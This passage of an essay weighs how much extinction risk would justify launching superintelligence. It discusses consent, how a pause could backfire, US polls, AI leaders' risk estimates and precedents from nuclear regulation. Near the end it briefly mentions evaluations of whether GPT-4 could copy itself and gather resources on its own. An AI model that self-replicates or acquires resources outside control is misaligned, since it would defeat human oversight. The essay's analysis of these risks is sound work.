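Jan Kulveit applied the same concern to Bostrom's surgery analogy. In his view, Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the trade-offs first. Likewise, one can study how a launch would affect people's interests without saying which person or institution should decide. He added that the actual decision process will probably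 not be the most legitimate one, so people may mostly want to know which way to nudge it.

This answer is a fair defense of doing the calculation. A doctor's survival statistics are useful whoever signs the consent form, but someone still has to sign it, and a launch has no equivalent of that signature. Doctors do operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask. But people can be asked about a launch, and most of them will still be alive in ten years.

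The surgery analogy therefore works for comparing the dangers of acting and not acting, but not for deciding who may give permission. A patient who chooses surgery accepts the risk only for themselves, while launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, both the 80-year-old who wants it now and the 20-year-old who would rather wait. The developer launching it might also profit greatly.

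Refusing to launch also affects people who haven't agreed to it, so a demand for consent doesn't by itself show that waiting is neutral. Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably object if other people's votes kept them from a possible cure. Most moral traditions treat killing a person as worse than failing to save one, which strengthens the objection to launching. That difference matters less if a ban would forcibly stop people from developing treatments they want.

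### How a pause could go wrong

Somebody would also have to enforce a pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Pausing AI development, or even calling for a pause, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. If calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, later warnings may carry less weight. A pause might also lead developers to move to less cooperative states or into secret programs, and an exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian to military use, with less public oversight. Countries might cheat on an international agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

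Bostrom also worries about what happens during the pause. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. People would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other risks that better AI might reduce. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control that pushes society toward totalitarianism. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without improving safety.

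Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom suggests this might happen if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group would prefer to wait and could postpone the launch again.

He gives no probabilities for these failures, but his simplest model can be used to estimate how much the last one, a delay that becomes permanent, matters. Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year and death rates start at their actual level and rise as people age. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best delay is about 15 years, which is better than launching immediately if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 37 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best delay is about 8 years, and that chance must be below about 7 percent. A small chance of a permanent ban is therefore a serious objection to a pause when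 the launch risk is moderate, but a weak one when it is high. This calculation counts only existing people. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would consider a ban lasting generations a much smaller loss.

The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause while it is ahead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might become bureaucratic or push work into the military. An effective worldwide ban would leave rivals fewer places to continue but would be the hardest to undo. He acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

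These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but a launch can also go wrong politically. The leading company might skip its safety tests under pressure from rivals, or a government might seize the system. A fair comparison would include the political failures of both launching and pausing, but Bostrom's list covers only those of pausing.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys show that many Americans are worried about AI and want more caution. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Most did not support developing human-level AI until developers can prove that it is safe and controllable, and three-quarters wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so the survey's methods deserve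 scrutiny. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, says in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that it recruited people at random by text message and through an online panel and weighted the sample to match the national population. It reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Taken literally, "until proven safe" implies a p* of almost zero. Few respondents can have meant that, since nobody can prove that a car or a medicine is completely safe. Their answers are better evidence about who should bear the burden of proof than about p*. Most people want developers to show that AI is safe before they build it.

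A poll that Public First conducted online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026 came closer to asking about a trade-off. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43 percent of Americans found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if that was necessary to make AI safer, while 37 percent would take the risk for American leadership. 48 percent agreed to a pause in developing more advanced systems, and 31 percent wanted to continue because of the benefits. 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reports that about two-thirds see at least a moderate risk.

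Some people must therefore see a real danger and still want AI development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about AI's scientific benefits. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

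None of these results shows the largest risk people would accept. A person who wants to slow AI development might have a p* of 0.1 percent or 30 percent, depending on how dangerous they think AI is now. The polls also cover only Americans, who are richer than most of the people a launch would affect.

Pollsters could learn more by adapting the standard gamble that health economists use. They could ask people what risk of killing everyone they would accept in exchange for several centuries of healthy life, and what risk they would accept for the same benefit from a treatment that endangered only themselves. Anyone who accepted a higher risk from the private treatment would be reluctant to gamble with other people's lives, and Bostrom's and Jones's formulas leave out that reluctance.

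Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 percent is one of the few answers in this form, although he would accept that risk in exchange for knowledge, not longer lives. Häggström declines to give his own number but says it is well below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

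### Leaders who give a figure and proceed

Some people building AI have named much higher risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected their statements in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20 percent.

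Outside forecasters are often less worried. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the average estimate on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026 implied about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. People voting on a launch would have to deal with this disagreement, because a voter whose break-even probability (p*) is 5 percent should accept a launch if the forecasters are right but reject it if Hubinger is.

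Amodei's p* isn't necessarily above 25 percent. "Really, really badly" needn't mean that everyone dies, and one company wouldn't prevent superintelligence by stopping. Suppose a company thinks its own system would carry a 15 percent risk, but that if it stopped, a rival would launch one with a 20 percent risk. Going ahead then looks better even to someone who would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Häggström says that Amodei presents pushing forward on AI capabilities as the only option.

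Every company can reason this way. If each believes that it is slightly more careful than the others, all of them will go ahead at risks that none would choose alone, and the competition leaves less time for safety work. The argument also gives a company that believes it a strong reason to support binding rules, because if the rules stopped its rivals too, holding back would no longer mean letting a less careful company go ahead. Binder's model also supports such rules, because in it actors concerned with their own survival accept more risk than is best for humanity.

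The companies' position also has several of the features Knutsson considers most troubling. The possible harm is as great as it could be, the people exposed haven't agreed to the risk, and the decision-makers stand to gain more than most people. Axios noted that Hubinger's statement came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Leaders would share the danger, which gives them a reason to be careful, but that doesn't justify imposing it on others, just as it wouldn't for a taxi driver who jumped the bridge.

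### Limits for other technologies

Axios remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The UK nuclear regulator's annual risk limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are thousands of times lower than most p* values for superintelligence.

Much of the gap comes from the size of the benefit. Suppose living near a nuclear plant is worth $100 a year to a resident because electricity is cheaper. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, the resident's p* is $100 divided by $10 million, or 1 in 100,000 per year, which lies between the regulator's two limits. A benefit of $100 can't justify a large risk of death, but Bostrom assumes a benefit worth many lifetimes. Patients often accept risks of several percent when medicine offers a comparable benefit, as with surgery for a fatal disease.

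The rest of the gap reflects how regulators use limits. A limit applies to people who haven't individually agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it, so it has to protect residents whose electricity gets no cheaper. It also has to cover many plants over many years. And engineers can usually make a plant much safer than break-even requires at a reasonable cost.

The first atomic test is a closer precedent, because some physicists had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had told her he would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. If Compton had expected the bomb to save a net 230,000 lives and had counted only people then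 alive, his p* would have been 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the limit Buck reported.

The figure is secondhand, and what the project did was less reassuring than a strict limit would be. Häggström writes that three physicists examined the danger and found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945, and the public had no say because the project was secret. Häggström sees a parallel with GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for further research, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

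If safety improves slowly, holding superintelligence to a nuclear standard would deny its benefits to many people now alive. If the risk of a launch started at 20 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, it would take 72 years to reach 1 in 10,000, and most people alive today would be dead by then. If the risk halved every year, it would take 11 years.
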